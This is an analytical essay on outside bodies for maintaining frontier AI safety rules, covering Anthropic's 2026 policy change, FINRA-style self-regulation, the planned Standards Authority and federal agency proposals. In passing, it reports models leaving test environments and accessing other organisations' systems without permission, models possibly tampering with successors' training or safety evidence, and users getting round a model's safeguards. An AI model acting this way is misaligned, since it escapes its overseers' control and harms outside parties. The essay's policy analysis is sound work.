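# Maintaining shared AI safety rules through bodies outside the companies

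## Why AI safety rules need a keeper outside the companies

A shared AI safety rule is a safety requirement that applies in the same form to several competing AI developers. The rules discussed here concern frontier developers, which are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three have adopted safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own models. Each developer can rewrite its own framework. A rule-keeping body would take over some of that work. It is an organisation outside any single developer that writes, checks, enforces or amends shared safety rules, and it could be a government agency, an industry-funded regulator, a private firm working under a government licence, or an international organisation.

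The catastrophic risks in question are biological weapons, cyberattacks on the systems that a society depends on, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people running them. For biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one for models that can stand in for the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon. For loss of control, Anthropic's near-term worry is about models at work inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence that people use to judge its safety. In each case, most of the damage would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer.

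### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. It was based on if-then commitments: if a model passed a set level of capability, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The ASL-3 safeguards include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

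On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that arrangement with two lists: what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For help with already known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the two lists are nearly the same, since Anthropic expects to satisfy its own recommendation but does not guarantee it. They differ more at the higher threshold, where a model could replace the rare experts. There, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, but it recommends that the industry have protections strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model.

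Anthropic's stated reason is "a collective action problem", in which each party does better by looking after itself, although all would gain if all held back. The public is exposed to the total risk from every developer. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for, so by its own account it loosened its promise before any rival had forced it to.

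Anthropic (2026) defends the change more fully in the post announcing it. Thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. This uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case to put to other companies and to governments, at a time when policy had swung towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for the higher levels were also beyond any single company. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state-level hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it says it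 declined because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It now offers instead a roadmap of public goals on which it grades itself, a risk report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, outside review of those reports.

This defence is reasonable, but a company that just wanted more freedom would say roughly the same thing, and an outsider could not easily tell the difference. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Some of those revisions may well have tightened the policy, but the company writing them was itself under competitive pressure. Anthropic itself concludes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best under third parties with authority over all the relevant frontier developers. Those third parties would decide which developers have to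 make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether the case is good enough.

### A worked example with two companies

Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model. Each can test its model for 30 days first or release it immediately without testing. The table gives each company's profit, using invented numbers in arbitrary units.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gains 10, B gains 10 | A gains 4, B gains 14 |
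| **A skips** | A gains 14, B gains 4 | A gains 6, B gains 6 |

If B tests, A gets 10 by testing and 14 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 4 by testing and 6 by skipping. A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both skip and get 6 when they could both have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if A's managers care a good deal about safety, because they can see that testing alone leaves A with 4 and still leaves the public with B's untested model. This is a simplified version of Anthropic's argument. Promising each other to test doesn't help either, because a promise doesn't change any number in the table.

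Suppose any company that skips testing is certain to pay a penalty P. If its rival tests, skipping brings 14 − P, which is worse than the 10 from testing once P is above 4. If its rival skips, skipping brings 6 − P, which is worse than the 4 from testing once P is above 2. A guaranteed penalty above 4 therefore makes testing the better choice in both cases. With a penalty of 5, for instance, skipping yields 9 instead of 10 if the rival tests, and 1 instead of 4 if the rival skips. Both companies therefore test and gain 10 each, and neither pays the penalty.

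A fine that is too small may not get both companies to test. If the fine is 3, a company whose rival tests still prefers to skip (11 against 10), while a company whose rival skips prefers to test (4 against 3). The likely result is that one company tests and earns 4, while the other skips and earns 11 even after paying the fine. This assumes that every company that skips is caught. If detection is uncertain, the fine has to be larger.

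The two companies could keep to the rule without a penalty, because they will probably face the same choice again with each new model. Suppose each company tests as long as the other has always tested, and stops testing for good after the first breach. A company that cheats then earns 14 once and 6 in every later round, instead of 10 in every round. If it values profit in the next round at a fraction d of profit now, staying honest is worth 10/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 14 + 6d/(1 − d). Honesty is worth more when d is above one half, so companies that are patient enough can in principle keep a safety rule going by themselves.

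This cooperative solution depends heavily on two conditions. First, no single round can be so valuable that winning it outweighs all the later ones, which is a strong assumption in an industry where developers think an early lead might be decisive. Second, each company has to be able to see whether the other really tested. Anthropic's policy contains similarly conditional commitments. The company aims to stay in line with its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. But rivals have little reason to open their test records to one another, so even the cooperative solution seems to need an outsider to check them.

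### Whether market incentives are enough

Some people in the industry think developers already have enough reason to be careful. A company whose model helped cause a disaster would lose customers and face lawsuits and years of investigation. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expressed a version of this view in September 2026, at a meeting of AI executives hosted by King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. Huang argued that safe deployment should be left to each company rather than pursued through a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026).

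The claim implies that the 14 in the table is too high. If skipping the tests carries an expected cost of more than 4 in lost business and legal damages, companies will test voluntarily and a rule-keeping body will add only paperwork. This could be true, and some evidence supports it. Anthropic says that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, before California, New York or the European Union had laws calling for them. Some companies also built comparable filters against biological weapons.

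But those were the affordable safeguards. Anthropic expects the later ones to cost far more, and it stopped making unconditional promises when it got to them. A company can also lose only about as much as it is worth. Suppose skipping the tests adds a one in a hundred chance of a disaster in which the company would lose 100 and everyone else would lose 10,000. The company's expected loss is 1, which lowers its payoffs for skipping to 13 and 5. Those are still better than 10 and 4, so the company skips. Everyone else's expected loss is 100, but the company doesn't count it. Market discipline works well on faults that are frequent and easy to trace to a product. A rare catastrophe is nearly the opposite case, because customers may get no clear signal until it happens.

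Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). The attacks are weaker evidence than he suggests, since an attack can happen even when no developer has skimped on safety. But they do show that existing incentives do not prevent all serious harm.

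Huang's position is closer to Russell's than it first looks. Days after the Scottish meeting, he told the interviewer Ezra Klein that if the labs cannot make their models safe, the labs should be shut down. Somebody would have to establish that a lab had failed and then shut it down, and a lab is poorly suited to do either.

### Four jobs, and what "outside" means

Keeping a rule alive for years takes four kinds of work.

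Writing the rules means deciding what developers must do, in terms exact enough that an outsider could tell whether they had done it. "Test for 30 days before release" is a start, but it leaves open which tests to run and what result should stop a release. Anthropic had trouble with its biological thresholds because the science is immature, and an outside body would face the same problem.

Checking means finding out whether each developer followed the rules. An independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims, can do part of this.

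Enforcing means attaching a consequence to a breach that costs more than the breach gains, which in the worked example is anything above 4.

Amending means changing the rule as models change, without letting the companies loosen it whenever it starts to pinch.

One organisation need not do all four jobs. An agency might write the rules while evaluators check compliance and courts enforce them. But neglecting one job tends to make the others less effective. Penalties don't deter violations if nobody checks for them, and a rule written for last year's models, even if well enforced, protects only against the risks those models posed.

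Anthropic's policy is a useful test of these terms because it includes outsiders. The company has said it will appoint expert reviewers, free of major conflicts of interest, who will see its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish their criticism. In February 2026 it added that its current models did not yet require this and that it was running pilots. These reviewers would do a significant part of the checking, but Anthropic would still choose them, write and amend the policy, and decide what follows from a bad review.

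"Outside the companies" therefore excludes a company's own safety team, its board committees, and any trust or foundation that controls a single developer, however independent the trustees are. Such a trust may be able to make its own company test, but that doesn't change what the rival does. In the table, the company gets 4 by testing instead of 6 by skipping if the rival skips, and 10 instead of 14 if the rival tests. The trustees face the same dilemma as the managers, perhaps with better motives. A body that many developers fund together counts as outside because no one company controls it, though all of them acting together might.

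### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles show that a set of common commitments can leave much of this work undone. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, published these ten principles on AI, which grew out of the King's September meeting. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. The principles include the claims that prudence at the frontier is common sense and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.

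Accounts differ on how far the companies have bound themselves. Thesis9 says they signed the text. Freedom Bunker reports that none has formally signed, although the BBC says they agreed to the principles, and that royal sources treat the companies' role in the drafting and presence at the launch as voluntary support. Ditchley's announcement names participants but no signatories, which fits Freedom Bunker's account better.

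The principles took shape in confidential discussions that Ditchley facilitated, and the companies helped to draft them. The text is mostly too general to serve as a rule. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) points out that almost any product could meet "safe, honest and transparent by design", because nobody has defined the test. The text under the headings is more detailed, and Thesis9, drawing on Politico, mentions a provision that a checker could use. It says people should be able to appeal to a human when AI has played a part in the gravest decisions affecting them in health, justice, education and security.

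However, Thesis9 finds no body that checks whether companies live up to the principles, and Freedom Bunker notes that companies have no duty to report. The King told his guests that the principles "are not, and could never be, the final word", as quoted in LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. Ditchley promises to keep supporting international efforts with its partners, but its announcement assigns nobody to revise the text.

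Embarrassment is essentially the only means of enforcement. Thesis9 makes the best case for it, arguing that when a company commits publicly in front of a head of state, journalists and campaigners can point to the gap between what it welcomed and what it did. This is a penalty of sorts, but it seems unlikely to outweigh the gain from releasing a month early, particularly when the commitment's wording leaves the company so much room to argue that no gap exists.

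Ditchley says the principles' aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", so it would be unfair to judge them as a failed regulator. Freedom Bunker reports that, for the gravest dangers, the drafters called for international agreement on red lines covering biological weapons, AI that replicates itself on its own, and attacks on critical systems. It also reports that they wanted those who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards to be held accountable, but the reports of the launch do not specify to whom.

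## An industry-funded standards body, with or without government above it

The Dumfries House Principles do not specify who would enforce a developer's commitments. In 2026, several AI executives promoted giving this role to a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members, usually under a government agency. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

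### How FINRA works

FINRA, a private non-profit organisation, oversees about 3,200 firms and their 630,000 registered representatives, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Its rules cover subjects such as record-keeping, fraud and the supervision of staff. In 2025 it conducted 970 risk-based examinations of firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations with a specific cause. It barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. It also suspended four firms and expelled one.

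The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* makes it unlawful for a broker to trade securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association, with an exception for brokers that trade only on an exchange they belong to. In practice, FINRA is the only such association brokers can join, so a broker that dislikes a FINRA ruling cannot resign and keep trading as before.

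The firms FINRA oversees also fund it. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) forecasts operating revenue of $1,623 million. About two thirds of that comes from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on a firm's gross revenue, trading volume and number of representatives. Most of the rest comes from charges for services such as registration and qualification exams. FINRA leaves fines out of the budget, so it can cover its costs without them.

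The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets, supervises FINRA and can overrule its decisions. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires FINRA to file every rule change with the SEC, which either approves it in advance or has a limited time to suspend it. The SEC also examines FINRA and oversees its budget, governance and staff pay. Congress can question both bodies, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews how well the SEC supervises FINRA.

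Suppose a FINRA examiner finds that a broker has falsified its records. FINRA brings a disciplinary case, which people from other brokerage firms may help decide. A broker that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA can expel a broker that ignores the result, and a broker cannot lawfully trade without membership. If FINRA is too lenient, the SEC can itself suspend the broker for up to a year or revoke its registration. FINRA's power over the broker therefore comes from Congress, and a public agency can step in when FINRA misuses that power or fails to use it.

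### Hassabis's plan for testing before release

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a version for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). His essay calls on the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight, paid for mostly by industry. The body would need a lot of money to hire leading technical staff and buy enough computing power to test the largest models.

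The body would decide which developers to govern using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The thresholds would rise as models improved. They would apply to models from any country, whether the developer kept them private or let anyone download them. Models below the thresholds, including most of those built by start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

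An advantage of this benchmark-based definition over one based on spending or computing power is that it would cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. But whoever chooses the benchmarks effectively decides which companies are members. A developer might also try to keep a model's scores just below the threshold. Hassabis expects the opposite, because he thinks companies will want the prestige of the frontier label. That seems plausible while review is voluntary, but less so once the label brings a risk that the body will block a release.

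At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that shared its model two days before launch would still meet the terms. Reviewers would look for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests. Hassabis would also encourage the labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, keep internal security strong and fund safety research adequately.

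Hassabis writes that once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", formalisation "could quickly follow". A frontier model would then have to pass the assessment before its developer could offer it in the US market. He does not say who would judge that the assessment was good enough, or by when.

The body would begin by developing its tests with the labs and would update them perhaps every quarter, dropping those that had become too easy. In time it would write its own "held-out" tests, which developers would not see beforehand. These are intended to prevent overfitting, where a model does well on familiar questions without having the general quality that the questions are meant to measure.

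The body's most far-reaching power, which Hassabis mentions in a single clause, would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough. This would address Anthropic's complaint that a company pausing alone might leave the world less safe. It would also be the hardest power to use, because a slowdown would set each lab back far more than a month's delay on one product. Hassabis doesn't explain who could order the slowdown or what would happen to a lab that kept going.

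Within about a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the essay to varying degrees, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. TechCentral connects this agreement to the shutdown of the AI model Fable 5 about a month earlier, which had shown that the US government could switch off a leading model overnight. If that is right, the companies wanted predictability at least as much as restraint. That needn't count against the plan, since brokers also benefit from knowing the rules, but it does make the companies' support for a federally supervised body weak evidence of how they would behave once the threat of sudden government action faded.

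### Thomas's plan to put the Frontier Model Forum under an agency

Three months before Hassabis, Harvard Law School student Mark Thomas published a plan that relies more on legislation, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Thomas wants Congress to create a new supervising agency for AI and to require every company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation. The thresholds could combine computing power, revenue and spending on AI research. The agency could draw on the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office that already tests some frontier models.

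Thomas would use the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory organisation. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded this industry group, and all the major American frontier developers except xAI belong to it. The Forum now works on frontier safety and common standards, and helps its members coordinate how they manage risk. But it has no legal authority over them, membership is voluntary, and no government agency supervises it. Thomas's statute would change all three. Members' fees would fund the Forum, so it would not depend on Congress for money each year. The agency would have the final say over its rules and penalties.

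In Thomas's example, a developer builds a model that scores above a set level on the Forum's benchmark for biological risk. The developer must then run specified further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, it has to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and impose fines that have the force of federal law. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could go to court to have the model suspended.

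Thomas and Hassabis differ most on timing. Hassabis would start with voluntary review and make it compulsory when the tests are ready, whereas Thomas would make membership compulsory from the start and let the members develop the tests afterwards. Thomas's order fits the problem better, because a voluntary phase doesn't change the payoffs in the worked example with companies A and B, and a company still gains by skipping the tests. But there is a practical argument for Hassabis's order. If a government made companies pass a bad test, it would delay useful models without making anyone safer, and it might discredit the whole scheme.

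### How the plan lost its government

In July 2026 a federally supervised body looked fairly likely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration could soon converge on a regulator similar to FINRA. The White House considered a government-industry partnership, and officials drafted an executive order for it.

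The order then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which cites reporting by the technology news site The Information. Alina Maria Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on the same reporting. Both explanations could easily be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that they should agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Congress was also moving slowly, with midterm elections coming in November.

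On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

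According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release and set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also accredit independent auditors and spell out how the labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to supplement its testing, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

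Membership was also unsettled. The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, though the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models crossed the thresholds. The group had discussed possible chief executives or chairs, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It had not yet approached some of the people on its list. The largest gap is the lack of any account of the Authority's enforcement powers in the reports Stan found.

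By early December 2026 there was still no reliable public report of a launch, a charter, a chief executive or a list of members. Meanwhile, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed a two-page accord on safety controls, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Joe Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

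The accord includes Meta and xAI, which the three founders of the Authority had not brought in. It also creates demand for auditors, whom the Authority plans to accredit, so the two could complement each other. But at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They may therefore choose their auditors before any body exists to accredit them.

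### What the missing agency would have done

The table compares Thomas's supervised body with the Authority as press reports describe it, on each of the four jobs involved in maintaining a rule.

| Job | Thomas's body, under an agency | The Authority, with no agency |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Members and independent directors propose rules, and the agency can reject them | The Authority sets standards, and no outsider has a veto |
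| Checking | Members must submit to audits and hand over test results | Accredited auditors and outside testers look at what members agree to show them |
| Enforcing | Fines, suspension of a model or a ban, with the agency able to sue | No powers announced |
| Amending | Minor changes take effect at once, but the agency can suspend them | The Authority can change a standard whenever those in control agree |

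Enforcement suffers most. A private club can't impose a penalty greater than the value of membership, because the member would leave instead. The penalty in the worked example had to exceed 4. If membership of the Authority is worth only 3 to a company, perhaps because some customers look for its approval, the company can skip the tests, lose its membership and still come out ahead. A broker that lost its membership would lose its whole business.

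Contracts could close part of this gap. Each company could deposit a large sum that it would forfeit if it released an untested model, and a court could enforce the agreement. But compulsory membership is the one power that contracts can't replace, because companies choose whether to sign, and the least careful developers have the least reason to.

Removing the agency also removes a check on weakening the rules. Anthropic can revise its own safety policy whenever it likes, and a private authority could do the same with everyone's rules. Under Thomas's plan, the members would have to explain a weaker rule to an agency that could refuse it. A small developer that thought the large ones had designed a rule to keep it out could also object during public comment or ask the agency to intervene. Under the Authority, it would have to complain to its competitors or go to court under general competition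 law.

A body with no government above it could still be useful. Even without penalties, patient companies may keep testing if they can see that their rivals do, and they might open their records to auditors who report only whether the tests took place. The Authority could accredit such auditors, and shared definitions of an incident or an adequate test would help any later regulator. This benefit depends on all the important developers being members. If Meta or a Chinese company keeps releasing without tests, the members can see each other testing and still conclude that they are losing the market by holding back.

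### Where the comparison with brokers breaks down

Thomas estimates that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members. FINRA has 3,200 member firms, so it can expel an average one with little effect on its income. If a dozen members paid equal fees, each would provide about 8 per cent of an AI body's income, and expelling one could remove one of the world's most widely used AI systems from the market. The threat of expulsion may therefore not be credible. FINRA also disciplines mostly individuals, and in 2025 it suspended or barred 422 people, compared with five firms. AI has no comparable register of people who need a licence to train a model, so an AI body would have to discipline the company directly.

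Having few members also has advantages. Thomas points out that Bernie Madoff could hide his enormous investment fraud as one of thousands of brokers, while an agency could watch a dozen AI companies closely. This argument is good for obvious breaches, such as releasing a model without submitting it, but weaker for the breaches that would matter most, because a company can conceal a bad test result however few competitors it has. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, and asks for strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. Without a government agency above the standards body, the first two are harder to secure and the third is impossible.

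A dozen members can also agree among themselves more easily than thousands. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Thomas argues against this kind of worry that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. That addresses the cost of the rules but not their content. Hassabis wants labs to work with the body on critical weaknesses that appear after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, but one that lets people download its model cannot recall the copies. A rule about fixing weaknesses might therefore be sensible and still suit Google and OpenAI better than their open-source rivals, which is a good reason to have someone other than those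 companies approve it.

The science is another difficulty. A FINRA examiner can usually establish whether a broker kept the required records or took a customer's money, but no comparable method yet shows whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Neither Anthropic's quick tests nor its slower laboratory trials settled the question. Held-out tests stop developers from training to the questions, but the questions may still measure the wrong thing. In Thomas's example, the outcome depends on whether the further test results are "inadequate", and a company with a launch date has an incentive to say they aren't.

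Thomas suggests that rules could govern process, since it is easier to verify that a company ran the required tests than that its model is safe. This is probably the right place to start, because it would at least stop companies from skipping the tests, and the accumulated results might improve them. But a company can complete the procedure and still have an unsafe model, and an industry body under commercial pressure might be tempted to treat completion as proof of safety.

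AI could also cause harm that is much harder to recover from than the harm FINRA deals with. When a broker cheats a customer, FINRA makes repayment its priority, and in 2025 it ordered $17.1 million in restitution. After the Madoff fraud it created an office for whistleblowers, and after a price-fixing scandal in 1994 the SEC required more diverse boards with seats for the public. The victims suffered, but the markets survived and the rules improved. A catastrophe involving a biological weapon or loss of control might leave nobody able to pay the victims and no second chance to revise the rules. Thomas recognises this and concludes that an AI body must act before release. That is harder than FINRA's task, which is largely to supervise firms that are already trading, because the AI body would often have to rely on uncertain evidence to stop products that might be dangerous.

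Even a review before release may come too late. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models left their test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. In each case the model got out during testing, so a review tied to the launch date could have missed the danger. A body built around the 30-day window would also need rules for training, testing and internal use. The Authority's planned standards on incident reporting would help outsiders learn about such events, but only after they happen.

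### The case for public oversight, and the replies on expertise and speed

Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, argues that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has said much the same about AI, according to Stan. FINRA's structure supports them, because it depends on a statute that makes membership compulsory and an agency that can overrule it. A body without either may be run by the industry, as FINRA is, but it lacks what makes brokers obey FINRA.

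A private body may set weak rules, and it can also make stronger ones less likely. A company facing a new bill could point to the Authority and say that the problem is in hand. 李 reports one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. This is only one person's experience, but the Authority's history makes the concern hard to dismiss, because it began as a plan for federal oversight and went ahead after that oversight was dropped.

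Supporters of self-regulation reply that governments lack the expertise. Much of what a regulator would need to know is either commercially secret or known only to people who work inside the labs, and government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit those people. An industry-funded body could pay market salaries, and under Thomas's plan the labs could lend it safety researchers to help write audit rules. FINRA similarly defends its own arrangements by saying that it benefits from its member firms' expertise.

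Their other reply is that a standards body can change its rules faster than government can. Legislatures take years to change a law, and courts take years to interpret one, while a new model can make a test obsolete in months. According to Thomas, FINRA can put small changes into effect at once and usually completes a large revision in a few months. Hassabis's quarterly updates would be similarly fast.

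Both replies are strong arguments against writing technical tests into a statute, but much weaker arguments for doing without a supervising agency, because FINRA has one and still gets its expertise and most of its speed. An AI agency would need enough skilled people to recognise when the members had designed a bad biology test, which is a smaller job than designing each test itself, though still a difficult one to staff. Removing the agency might save a few months on major rule changes, but the public would lose compulsory membership, enforceable penalties and any outside veto over weaker rules.

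The best argument for the Authority is that it can start now. The White House has declined to act first, Congress is stuck, and three of the leading developers are willing to begin. They could work out common tests and find out which ones don't work, and a government could later give the resulting standards legal force. Supporters can fairly say that waiting for a perfect statute would leave each company with only its own policy for longer.

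Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, wants a roadmap from voluntary rules to compulsory ones. Hassabis's essay proposes that the rules eventually become compulsory but sets no date. The White House accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A serious roadmap would name the official who decides whether the tests are ready, set a deadline for that decision, and state what happens if the official misses it. The companies could write some of this into the Authority's charter before it opens, for example by agreeing to publish each member's compliance record and to support a law by a fixed date, but they could not bind a company that refuses to join.

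## A government agency, or private regulators licensed by government

Unlike a voluntary body, a government can bind a company that refuses to join. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from its most advanced models, which began the shutdown of Fable 5. Officials had found that users could get round the model's safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that by August the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified.

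The United States lacks a standing law on when officials may stop a model and who must test it first. Legislators could assign the testing to a government agency or have the agency license private firms to do it.

### Three plans for a federal agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a law in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or run them badly. He would model regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a set amount of computing, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. This tester could be an agency or a private organisation that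 the government authorises and inspects.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, sets out the legislative detail. OpenAI had published a federal blueprint eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, goes through that blueprint provision by provision. ARI's blueprint followed in August.

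| Plan | Who writes the standards | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Each developer writes its own safety framework, and an agency can issue guidance | The developer, then at least one independent evaluator | An agency, possibly only through a court, on four listed grounds |
| ARI | A federal regulator sets minimum standards for every developer's framework | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | The government, at once, but for only 72 hours unless it goes to court |
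| OpenAI | CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, working with developers | CAISI before release, plus certified private assessors | Only the developer |

Anthropic's framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would test its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, question the company, examine its most capable models and publish a review.

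The agency could act if the company had not completed or published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found in its assessment that a significant risk of catastrophe remained despite the safeguards. In either case, it could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

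The framework is looser than the aviation comparison suggests. An aircraft design needs a certificate before it carries passengers, but the framework would not require anyone to certify a model before release. One of its optional safeguards against government overreach would also bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If the agency's scientists thought a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a qualified evaluator with enough time and access disagreed, the agency could not act. The safeguard might protect companies from political interference, but it would make the choice of evaluator extremely important.

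ARI's plan gives the government more of the work. It covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It applies to models used only internally as well as those sold, so it could address dangers that appear before launch. The regulator would write minimum standards, drawing on companies' practices, CAISI's analysis and independent research. Government examiners would then check whether each developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework meets the federal minimum.

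The second question matters because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. Under Anthropic's plan, an evaluator could criticise such a framework, but it would not have to meet a federal minimum. ARI would eventually let private verifiers help with the first question, but it permanently reserves the second for government.

ARI also gives senior officials an emergency power to halt development, internal use or release, and to recall a model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This seems better than making the agency sue first, because a day's delay could matter a great deal with a model that helps attackers, while 72 hours off the market is tolerable if the alarm proves false.

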